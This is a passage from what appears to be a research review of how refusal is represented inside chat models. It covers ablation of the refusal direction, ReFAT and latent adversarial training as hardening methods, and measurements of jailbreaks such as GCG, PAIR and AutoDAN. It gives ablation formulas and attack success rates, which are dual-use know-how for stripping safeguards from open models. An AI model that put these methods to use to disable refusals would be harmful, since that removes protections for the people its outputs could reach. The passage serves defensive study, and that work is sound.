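Here h is the mean activation on the original harmful requests. The jailbreak could still change everything else about the activation. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks, and Yu and colleagues concluded that restoring this component effectively disables them. If a jailbreak had left the component at its usual level, restoring it would have made little difference. The result is good evidence that suppressing the direction is a necessary part of how these jailbreaks work, though not that it is the only part.

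However, the restoration may have been too strong. Arditi and colleagues had found that adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so a restoration that overshoots the original level would block any jailbreak, whatever its mechanism. To check for side effects, Yu and colleagues scored the models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades open-ended answers. Llama-3 8B's score fell only from 65.9 to 65.5 on MMLU and from 7.24 to 7.07 on MT-Bench. These small drops are reassuring but hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding. Setting a harmless prompt's component to the harmful average is almost the same as adding the difference in means, so the model should have refused MT-Bench's harmless questions and scored much lower.

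Other research links jailbreaks to suppressed safety signals. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had already found that jailbreaks tend to reduce the cosine similarity between a model's activations at the end of the request and a harmfulness direction. *JailbreakLens* (2024) examined individual attention heads and MLP layers. Every jailbreak method it tested weakened the components that signal refusal and strengthened those that signal agreement, though to different degrees. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction at each layer as a feature for detecting jailbreaks.

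Yu and colleagues call suppression of the refusal direction a universal mechanism, which is too strong. *HARC* (2026) estimates harmfulness and refusal separately and reports that PAIR prompts activate the refusal direction but make the harmfulness component negative. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppresses both. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppresses refusal but leaves harmfulness intact, which fits a 2025 objection that jailbroken models may still recognise harmful requests. The results for PAIR may differ because Yu and colleagues estimated a single direction at the last token of the user's turn, which may have mixed harmfulness with refusal.

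### Why zero is not a neutral value

Zero, the value that plain ablation gives the component along r, has no special meaning unless harmless prompts happen to lie there. Suppose the component averages 3 on harmless prompts and 7 on harmful ones. Setting it to zero moves a harmful prompt past the harmless average and 3 units beyond it, where the later layers may rarely encounter an activation. Yu and colleagues set it to 3 instead:

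x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·s)

Here s is the mean activation on harmless prompts. Histograms from Yu and colleagues show that the harmless average is well away from zero in Llama-3 8B but closer to it in Gemma 2B, one of the models in the 2024 paper. They warn that zeroing the component may fail to stop refusal or may degrade the model's output. Arditi and colleagues had zeroed a direction in Llama-3 8B with little loss of ability, but they used one selected direction at every layer, whereas Yu and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each layer.

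Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, turned the same correction into a general method. A linear function has no constant term, whereas an affine function can have one. Measuring refusal from zero treats it as a linear function of the activation. Marshall and colleagues measure it from the harmless average and then add a chosen multiple of the difference in means, d:

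x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·s) + αd

Whatever a prompt's original component, setting α to 0 changes it to the harmless average (3 in the example), and setting α to 1 changes it to the harmful average (7). Steering alone would leave the average harmful prompt 4 units above the average harmless one.

The team applied this formula at a single layer near the middle of each of ten models. It controlled refusal more consistently than steering alone, but not perfectly. Llama-3 8B, for example, responded most consistently at α values of −0.5 and 1.5, rather than 0 and 1. The strongest evidence for the correction came from an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It produced nonsense under plain ablation but coherent text with the correction. In preliminary experiments, more thorough erasure with LEACE did not improve control and often made it worse.

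The correction adds the same constant to every prompt's activations, so it doesn't change how much information about harmfulness the ablation removes. It only makes the resulting activations more typical, so researchers who test a hardened model are less likely to mistake broken output for refusal that survived the ablation.

### The training objective

ReFAT fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. At each step, the method decides at random, with probability 0.5, whether to remove the refusal direction while the model processes the harmful requests. It never alters the activations for harmless ones. The loss is:

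refusal loss = −z log P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − z) log P(refusal, direction intact)

utility loss = −log P(helpful answer)

total = refusal loss + utility loss

z is 1 when the method removes the direction and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model refuses with probability 0.95 normally and 0.10 without the direction. Its refusal loss is then 0.05 normally and 2.3 without the direction. Almost all the pressure to change therefore comes from the steps with the direction removed, where the model can reduce the loss only by learning to refuse from the remaining information.

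The refusal direction can shift as training updates the weights, so the method recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. It removes the direction across the last 75% of the layers, using a separate estimate for each layer. The training set combines 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones from the circuit breaker data with 150 examples from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Yu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data because longer training tended to cause overfitting and raise the average attack success rate.

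ReFAT adds little computation to training. It runs 64 extra prompts every four steps, an average of 16 per step, which is half the batch size of 32 that the team used for Llama-3 and Mistral. Each step therefore takes 1.5 forward passes, which compute the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Embedding-space adversarial training takes 11 of each, and R2D2 takes 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes.

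The paper is unclear about exactly how the direction is removed during training. Its loss and pseudocode subtract d from the activations, while its text describes removing the direction. For an average harmful prompt at a single layer, subtracting d has the same effect as the corrected ablation, because 7 − 4 = 3. But a prompt that starts at 8 ends up at 4 after subtraction and at 3 after corrected ablation. The difference is larger when the operation is repeated across layers, because each layer passes its activation on to the next. Subtracting d at many layers could push a prompt far beyond the harmless average, whereas repeating an ablation along the same direction has no further effect. Brugere and colleagues note that there is no public code for ReFAT that could settle the question. Recomputing the direction may not be essential. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) trains Llama-3 8B in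 a similar way and reports a better balance between robustness and general ability with one fixed direction than with recomputed ones.

Yu and colleagues justify using the refusal direction by arguing that it approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random unit vectors, adding each vector to the activations at all layers and measuring how much it reduced the model's preference for a refusal over a compliant answer. Refusal directions from the last few layers were close to the most damaging. But random vectors are a weak baseline, because they are nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters for refusal. The comparison shows only that the refusal direction is far more damaging than a random one. The team would have had to compare it with perturbations from an optimised search, such as the one in LAT, to show that it is close to the worst case.

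### Results under ablation and jailbreaks

The main evaluation used 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives ASRs in percent, averaged over three automated judges. Refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but doesn't remove the refusal direction, so comparing the two shows the effect of the removal. The ablation attack replaces the component along the refusal direction with its average over harmless requests. Yu and colleagues could not train Gemma with R2D2 because of memory and stability problems.

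| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | HumanJailbreaks | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, undefended | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| Embedding-space training | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
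| Mistral 7B, undefended | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| Embedding-space training | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, undefended | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
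| Embedding-space training | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

ReFAT gave by far the best protection against ablation in every model. With it, ablation raised Llama-3 8B's ASR by only 2.8 points over the rate without an attack. The share of the gain that came from removing the direction during training varied by model. Refusal training alone barely helped Llama-3, but it accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in Gemma, where it cut the ASR from 92.8% to 44.2%.

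The team tested LAT using a Llama-3 8B checkpoint released by LAT's developers, and the ASR was 45.0% under ablation. They did not retrain the checkpoint on ReFAT's data, so this comparison is less direct than the others. Still, the result suggests that training against optimised internal perturbations does not by itself protect a model against ablation of the refusal direction.

Training can make a model more resistant to jailbreak prompts without making it more resistant to ablation. In Llama-3, embedding-space training was slightly better than ReFAT against GCG but much worse against ablation. In Gemma, embedding-space training cut GCG's success rate from 61.4% to 14.9% but left the model more vulnerable to ablation than refusal training did. One possible explanation is that it makes the refusal direction harder for a prompt to suppress, but refusal still depends on that direction just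 as much. Editing the weights to remove the direction would then still disable refusal.

AutoDAN's results also count against the idea that all jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. Against Mistral with ReFAT, AutoDAN succeeded on 28.5% of requests and direct ablation succeeded on 21.1%. If AutoDAN only suppressed the refusal direction, it would be surprising for it to succeed more often than an attack that removes the direction entirely.

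The strength of the ablation attack is uncertain. It reached 53.3% on the undefended Llama-3 8B, whereas Muhamed and colleagues later reported 85% for standard ablation on that model. Different prompts and judges could explain the gap, but Yu and colleagues also read the direction at only one token, without searching across layers and tokens for the most effective candidate as Arditi and colleagues did. A stronger attack might have done better against the hardened models too. The protection has also been hard to reproduce. In 2026, Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT from its description with other refusal data and found that, on average, ablation did more harm to those models than to undefended ones.

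ReFAT had little effect on general ability:

| Model | MT-Bench, before and after | MMLU, before and after | XSTest compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7.24, 6.98 | 65.9, 65.2 | 97.2%, 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.02, 6.94 | 58.9, 58.2 | 92.4%, 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 6.60, 6.53 | 52.0, 52.4 | 89.2%, 88.7% |

XSTest compliance is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answers. All the training methods in the main table used XSTest examples, so the scores may understate over-refusal on other kinds of borderline requests. The three ReFAT models refused 0, 2 and 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which a model should refuse.

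Some GCG prompts still defeated the hardened Llama-3. In the examples Yu and colleagues give, the prompt led the model to answer in Italian or very colloquial English. They attribute these failures to the harmless prompts they used to calculate the direction, which come from a narrower range of language, and recommend a more varied set. Such failures would make sense if the model had learned to refuse without one particular estimate of the direction, but the signal it used instead worked less well in some languages and styles.

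### What survival under ablation shows about the direction

The results show that refusal in the hardened models does not depend entirely on the direction that the attack removed, but they don't show what else it depends on. Yu and colleagues do not say whether they re-estimated the direction after training or reused the one from the undefended model. If they reused it, training may simply have moved refusal to a different direction. If they re-estimated it, such a shift alone cannot explain the result.

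Recomputing the direction during training makes it less likely that refusal will simply move to a new direction. If the new direction separates the two averages, the next estimate should capture it within four steps, and training will then penalise reliance on it too. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the averages are as far apart as a typical prompt is from its own class average, an estimate from 32 prompts per class would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the direction that an unlimited number of prompts would give. The random error might help, because the model would be trained to refuse with a range of nearby directions removed.

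Refusal could have spread over several directions, or later layers could restore it after the refusal direction is removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* points out that such repair would not require more refusal directions. Training could also mask the refusal direction. ReFAT removes only the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so training could lower the loss by enlarging some other difference between those activations until it dominated the estimate of the refusal direction.

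Coalson and Hong describe ReFAT as defending the existing refusal mechanism against suppression, in contrast to their own method, which builds additional directions. This fits the aim of the training, but the loss allows other outcomes. It rewards refusal when the usual signal is missing, which could strengthen a weak existing backup or create a new mechanism. Some training steps also leave the direction intact, so the model can keep using the old mechanism alongside the new one.

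The hardened Llama-3's answers suggest that something like this happened. Without an attack, it refuses the sample requests with a standard phrase. Under ablation, it begins in a playful or friendly tone, much as the undefended model does, and then declines or explains why the request is harmful. So the direction still seems to affect how the answer begins, but the refusal a sentence later seems to rely on something else. *HARC* finds that in undefended models, refusal activity returns strongly during the answers to successful DAN and PAIR prompts, but too late to change the outcome. ReFAT may teach a model to act on such a late signal, though a few sample answers cannot establish this.

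Yu and colleagues did not measure the geometry of the hardened models. All their activation plots, including those in the appendices, show undefended models. They do not report the cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after training, or separate results for ablating each direction. Even those results would not show whether the hardened models spread refusal over several directions or restore it in later layers after ablation. Testing this would require removing several directions at once and tracking whether the refusal signal returns in later layers.

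## Spring 2025: the refusal direction measured after latent adversarial training

At an ICLR workshop in April 2025, Abbas and colleagues presented a comparison of refusal directions before and after latent adversarial training (LAT), the kind of comparison that was missing for ReFAT. They estimated a refusal direction in three versions of the same chat model, then tested whether a direction from one version disabled refusal in another. They concluded that LAT had concentrated refusal, although they had expected it to disperse refusal so that no single vector would capture it well.

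### Three versions of Llama-2 7B

The undefended version is the Llama-2 7B chat model with Meta's ordinary safety training. The team made the other two by fine-tuning it with code from Casper and colleagues. They perturbed the input embeddings when training the first. For the second, they used untargeted LAT, perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32.

For each version, the team took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and calculated the difference between their mean activations at the last token in layer 14. They then ablated this direction at every layer and token while the model answered 520 other harmful requests, 420 from AdvBench and 100 that GPT-4 had written. Keyword matching proved unreliable for detecting refusals, so they read all the answers themselves.

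### What singular value decomposition measures

A difference in means reduces 100 pairs of prompts to one vector and hides how the pairs vary. To examine the variation, Abbas and colleagues subtracted the activation for each harmless prompt from that for its harmful partner, which gave 100 difference vectors. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the direction along which the vectors have the greatest total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the difference vectors and v is one of these directions, or components, its share is:

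share = sum over pairs of (v·dᵢ)² / sum over pairs of |dᵢ|²

This share is usually called the explained variance, and it can show variation between pairs that the difference in means averages out. Suppose SVD is applied to only two pairs, one about weapons with a difference of (4, 2) and one about fraud with a difference of (4, −2). The squared values add up to 32 along the horizontal axis and 8 along the vertical axis, so the first component explains 80% and the second 20%. The difference in means is (4, 0). It would also be (4, 0) if both pairs differed by exactly that amount, but then the first component would explain 100%.

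Strictly speaking, variance measures spread around the mean. Subtracting the mean in the example leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), so all the variance is now along the vertical axis and none is along the refusal direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) uses a similar matrix of differences, notes that its mean is the difference-in-means direction, and subtracts that mean to study the remaining spread. Abbas and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the mean, but they treat the first component as the main carrier of refusal, which makes sense only if they did not.

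| Model | First component | Second component | All other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.43% | 4.76% | 45.81% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.76% | 4.79% | 51.45% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 26% |

Embedding-space training had little effect on the combined share of the first two components, while LAT raised it from about 54% to 74%. The paper calls this a more concentrated representation, but the opening summary of an earlier LessWrong post about the work, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, calls it more distributed.

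Both accounts give the same figures for LAT, and both describe them accurately. The post's summary emphasises that LAT uses two substantial components where the other models use one. Its introduction and the later paper emphasise that those two leave less for the remaining components. The first component is about ten times the size of the second in the undefended model, but less than three times the size in the LAT model. Refusal may have become less one-dimensional even as the differences between harmful and harmless prompts came to occupy fewer dimensions overall.

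The second component's growth is more striking than the first's. The first component's share could have risen from 49.43% to 54% without the component itself changing, if everything else had shrunk by about 17%. Shrinkage of the smaller components can't explain the second component's growth, because even removing all of them from the undefended model would have raised its second component's share to only 8.8%.

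The second component's role is unclear. It could represent a further refusal signal, harmfulness as distinct from refusal, or a difference in subject matter. Comparing the effect of ablating the first two components together with that of ablating only one would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but the team ablated only the difference in means.

### Removing the directions

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused after ablation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The team did not try the direction from the embedding-space model on the other two models.

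| Model under attack | Its own direction | The undefended model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20.38 (16.91–23.85) | as own | 10.77 (8.10–13.44) |
| Embedding-space training | 38.08 (33.91–42.25) | 24.04 (20.37–27.71) | 13.65 (10.71–16.59) |
| LAT | 16.92 (13.71–20.13) | 25.77 (22.03–29.51) | as own |

Ablating the undefended model's own refusal direction made it stop refusing about 80% of the requests. Arditi and colleagues had measured an attack success rate of 79.9% for the same model without a system prompt. The requests and scoring differed, but the similar results suggest that the ablation worked as intended.

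When each model was attacked with its own refusal direction, the LAT model refused the fewest requests, 88 of the 520, compared with 106 for the undefended model and 198 for the embedding-space model. But the difference between the LAT and undefended models is 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4, and the intervals overlap. The paper's statement that LAT made the model more vulnerable to its own direction is therefore uncertain. There is also no sign that LAT protected the model from it.

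The embedding-space model's advantage is much larger, but it depends on the attacker using a poor estimate of the refusal direction. The model's refusal rate is 38.08% under attack with its own direction, 24.04% with the undefended model's, and 13.65% with LAT's. This pattern is expected when a re-estimated direction misses part of what the model still uses to refuse. An attacker who has the original Llama-2 can calculate the undefended direction as easily as the defender can, so testing the model only with its own direction would greatly overestimate its robustness.

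The ranking reverses when each model is tested with the most damaging direction the team tried on it. The LAT model refuses 16.92% of requests, the model with embedding-space training 13.65% and the undefended model 10.77%. LAT's direction was the most damaging for all three models, and the intervals for the LAT and undefended models do not overlap. Based on this comparison, the forum post's summary calls LAT the most robust of the three. The advantage is of little practical use, because the LAT model still fails to refuse about 83% of requests.

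Ablating either the undefended model's refusal direction or the one re-estimated from the LAT model removes most of the LAT model's refusals. By the causal test set out at the start, the refusal direction has persisted, and an attacker can still use it. But it has changed enough that testing the LAT model only with the undefended model's direction would overstate the refusal rate after ablation by almost nine points.

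The paper does not give refusal rates before ablation, so these rates have no baseline. The original Llama-2 refuses nearly all direct harmful requests, but the further training may have changed that. Casper and colleagues' procedure begins by training the model on undesirable text, and Abbas and colleagues say only that they adapted the training parameters. If Abbas and colleagues kept that first stage, some of the LAT model's failures to refuse may come from it rather than from ablation.

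### Why one model's direction works in another

Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT's perturbations lead the model to explore a broader space and learn a more comprehensive representation of refusal, which yields a more effective vector. The results for the three models fit this explanation, since the models with a larger share in the first component refused fewer requests after losing their own refusal direction. With only three models, however, that order would arise by chance one time in six.

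A more concentrated representation could also improve the vector by reducing sampling error, but this effect is too small to explain the difference. If the first component is roughly the difference in means, the shares imply that, for both LAT and the embedding-space model, an estimate from 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.99 with the direction from unlimited pairs. The embedding-space model's direction must therefore be systematically off target, and more prompts of the same kind would not fix it.

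Transfer between models is less surprising when they have a common origin. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies twelve chat models with about a billion parameters each. The models came from three runs of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. All three runs used the same data, and each produced four models. The four models from each run had the same safety training except for the order of the examples.

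Refusal directions from models that shared a pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Ablating the direction from another model in the same run increased harmful compliance as much, on average, as ablating the model's own. Directions from different pretraining runs were almost perpendicular and did not transfer. The coordinates of a network's activations are largely arbitrary, so two runs can represent the same feature along unrelated directions. When the team rotated one model's activations to match another's on the same prompts, the transferred direction had, on average, 90% of the effect of the model's own.

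All three models in the LAT experiment derive from the same Llama-2 model, so some transfer between them was likely whatever the training method. Abbas and colleagues call LAT's direction more universally applicable, but their evidence covers only these closely related models and gives no reason to expect the direction to work on Llama-3 or Qwen.

Among the sibling models studied by Chang and colleagues, a borrowed direction also worked better than a model's own. One model failed to refuse 28% of plain harmful requests before ablation, 80% after they ablated the direction selected for it, and about 93% after they ablated a sibling's. But when they ablated the model's own direction from the layer and token that had supplied the sibling's, the figure rose to 95%. The model therefore represented refusal at least as clearly as its sibling, but the direction selected for it was a weak estimate.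 Abbas and colleagues read every direction at the same layer and token, so their direction for the embedding-space model may also have been a weak estimate.

Refusal directions can transfer better from a later stage of training to an earlier one than the reverse. The LAT model's direction worked better on the undefended model than that model's own direction did, while the undefended model's direction worked worse on the LAT model than the LAT model's own. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it could not have revealed this difference. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes a comparable asymmetry between base models and the chat models made from them. Earlier work had successfully transferred refusal directions from chat models to base models, but the paper finds that directions from base models have only a limited effect on chat models.

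### Layers and separability

LAT might have moved refusal to a different part of the network, in which case a direction taken from layer 14 would no longer capture it. To check, the team estimated a direction at each layer and removed it at that layer. The layer 14 direction remained the most effective in all three models.

That conclusion depends on how one counts invalid answers. In the LAT model, ablation at layers 2 and 3 produced only invalid answers. At layer 4, about 7% of answers were refusals, 25% were invalid and the rest were valid answers without a refusal, according to a comment by one of the researchers under *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*. Judged by refusals alone, all three layers would seem to beat the 16.92% refusal rate recorded with the layer-14 direction, although that figure comes from ablation at every layer. Layer 14 is the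 better target only if attacks are judged by whether they produce usable answers, which is the sensible standard.

The team also plotted activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 along the two directions in which they varied most. In the LAT model, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more and separated only in later layers. This seems to conflict with the more concentrated differences at layer 14, but the plots omit that layer and show only two of thousands of dimensions. The two classes could still be easy to tell apart in the others. LAT can update weights on both sides of the perturbation, which makes the overlap at layers 1 and 2, below the perturbed layer, less puzzling than the team suggests.

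### Subject matter and the choice of training

The harmful and harmless prompts in this experiment differ in much more than harmfulness. One published example pairs a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for three tips for staying healthy. Brugere and colleagues describe Alpaca's topics as distant from those of harmful requests. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that activation differences in one small model were about a tenth as large when both sets of prompts covered the same subjects.

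Ablation gives some protection against this confusion, because removing a direction that reflected only subject matter should not disable refusal. The SVD shares lack this protection because the prompts are paired arbitrarily, so each difference vector also includes differences in subject among the harmless prompts, such as between cooking and health. If LAT compressed the model's representation of everyday subjects, the share of the first components could rise without any change in how the model refuses. Repeating the analysis with a second set of harmless prompts, or a new random pairing of the same ones, would have shown how stable the shares are. The paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

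The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the perturbations. The undefended model had no further training, so its differences from the LAT model could come from the extra training data. Abbas and colleagues did not include the control that Casper and colleagues had used for this, a model trained under random perturbations of the same size as LAT's. The nearest substitute is the model with embedding-space training, and its contrast with the LAT model suggests that the large second component does come from perturbing layer 4.

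The result may also have limited relevance to LAT as a defence against jailbreaks. The inner search in this version is designed to make the model worse at producing ordinary desirable text, most of which is not a refusal, so it is unlikely to find the refusal direction. The search in the targeted version by Sheshadri and colleagues should come much closer to it, yet the checkpoint that Yu and colleagues tested had only slight protection against ablation. Brugere and colleagues later retrained eight newer models with targeted LAT and got different results.

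## Summer 2025: harmfulness is represented apart from refusal

A well-behaved chat model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the usual refusal direction mixes whether the request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, posted in July 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two by studying cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The paper covers Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

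### Reading the model at two tokens

The team compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last template token, just before the answer. Both positions have access to the whole request, but the template affects refusal. Leaving out the template tokens after the request lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3.

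At each layer and token, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests to get a centre m₁, and those for answered harmless requests to get m₂. They then scored other activations x:

s = cos(x, m₁) − cos(x, m₂)

A positive score means a request is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused. The cases where the model misbehaved show what the score measures.

| Request | Nearer to, at the last request token | Nearer to, at the last template token |
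|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the last request token, activations cluster mainly by harmfulness. At the last template token, they cluster by whether the model refuses, from early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only from later layers in Llama-2. The team also checked the neighbouring tokens, but harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused clustered by harmfulness in all three models only at the last request token.

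The harmfulness direction is the difference in means at the last request token, and the refusal direction is the difference in means at the last template token. In Llama-2 their average cosine is about 0.1. That is above chance for 4,096 dimensions, but removing one direction would reduce the other's squared length by only 1%. In Llama-3.1 8B, *HARC* finds that the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, while in Qwen2.5 7B the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

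Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals on up to 94% of them and the refusal direction on up to 100%. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction. Because both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show whether they do different things, so the team needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal require opposite answers.

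### The reply-inversion test

They solved this by appending a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer therefore sounds like agreement for harmful requests and like refusal for harmless ones.

A request to kill the lights in a room is harmless despite the word "kill", so without steering the model should reply "No". If the harmfulness direction represents the model's assessment of the request, adding it should change the reply to "Certainly". If the refusal direction represents a tendency to decline, adding it should favour "No", and a single shared direction could not produce both effects.

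| Request | Steering | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Certainly |

The results on Qwen2 followed this pattern, and Zhao and colleagues report similar results on Llama-3 and with other wordings of the question. The two refusal-direction rows are weak evidence by themselves, because an intervention with no effect would also leave the reply unchanged. However, subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so the direction did affect the reply, as would be expected if it represented a tendency to decline.

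The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because adding it to the request's tokens alone had almost no effect. They also chose the question's wording separately for each model, since some models responded to the original request instead of the question.

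### What ablation leaves behind

Yu and colleagues had interpreted ablating the refusal direction as making a model treat harmful requests as harmless. The inversion test suggests a narrower effect, in which the model stops refusing these requests but may still represent them as harmful.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this in models with permanently ablated weights. It compared the base, chat and abliterated versions of four models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. How well a direction separates harmful from harmless prompts was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the abliterated models were within 0.003 of their chat counterparts.

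This reading used the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, rather than its value at the last request token. On the chat models, it gave a direction about 73 degrees from the usual refusal direction (a cosine of 0.29). The result therefore shows that information about harm survives abliteration, but not that the direction Zhao and colleagues defined survives.

Jailbreak prompts vary more. Zhao and colleagues averaged the score s over all layers at the last request token and counted a request as recognised if the average was positive. The table gives the percentage recognised among the harmful requests that each model answered.

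| Model | Adversarial suffix | Jailbreak template | Persuasion | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 | 54.6 |

Suffixes mostly suppress refusal and leave recognition of harm intact. Persuasion, which rewords the request with arguments for answering it, often removes recognition too. Templates often do the same in Qwen2. Even when harmful requests were plainly worded, Llama-3 and Qwen2 failed to recognize the harm in more than 40% of those they answered (last column).

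Prefilling is a special case because it leaves the activations for the request unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that these activations represented harm about as strongly for requests that models answered after prefilling as for requests they refused without it.

### How far to trust the harmfulness reading

Measuring harmfulness at the last request token is risky because the activation there also encodes the token itself. Llorente-Saguer points out that all AdvBench requests end with a full stop while Alpaca's typically do not, so punctuation alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, and removed it before taking any measurements. Chang and colleagues found that the last token accounted for readings along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, and they decided not to use the direction as a comparison for refusal. After they corrected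 for the last token, the ranking of requests was still substantially similar across models trained on the same data, so the readings did not depend on punctuation alone.

Sentence structure raises a similar problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) replaced the harmful meaning of prompts while preserving their structure, and the activations still clustered with those of the harmful originals. The inversion test is some evidence that the direction represents harmfulness, because there is no obvious reason for a punctuation signal to change a model's answer about harm. But a direction can encode both harmfulness and surface form, and the test does not measure how much of each.

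Harmfulness directions also seem to vary more between categories of request than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. In the inversion test on requests from this category, subtracting the matching harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No" every time, compared with 32% of the time for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average direction over all categories. A single harmfulness direction therefore misses differences between categories, and adversarial training could change how a model handles one category without changing the average direction much.

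### Harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning that breaks refusal changes a model's harmfulness scores. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, computing the loss only on the answers. The models began to answer harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed, even with the largest training set.

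The refusal direction also persisted after fine-tuning. The team computed a new difference in means at the last template token, using the harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered. Adding it to harmless requests still caused refusals, though slightly less effectively as the number of training examples grew. Fine-tuning seems to have mainly changed how the model used its internal signals, with less change to the signals themselves.

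This fine-tuning trains a model to stop refusing, the opposite of adversarial training for robustness, so it does not show how hardening affects the harmfulness representation. Harmful fine-tuning can succeed by changing how answers begin, whereas representation rerouting (RR) directly penalises similarity to the original activations on harmful text, and latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to withstand perturbed activations. Either method could alter the harmfulness representation, even though fine-tuning on a few hundred compliant answers did not.

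### From recognising harm to refusing

The separation suggests that training could make a model more robust either by helping it recognize more disguised requests as harmful or by strengthening the step from recognition to refusal. Research in 2026 on undefended models attributes much of the weakness to that step.

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated a recognition axis and an execution axis by disabling the attention heads most responsible for refusal. The recognition axis is roughly the difference between harmful and harmless activations with those heads disabled. The execution axis is roughly the same difference in the intact model, minus the recognition axis. These differences convey the idea, but the team found the axes by training linear classifiers.

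They then added the recognition axis while models responded to 100 ambiguous prompts.

| Model | Prompts given a harmful interpretation | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% |

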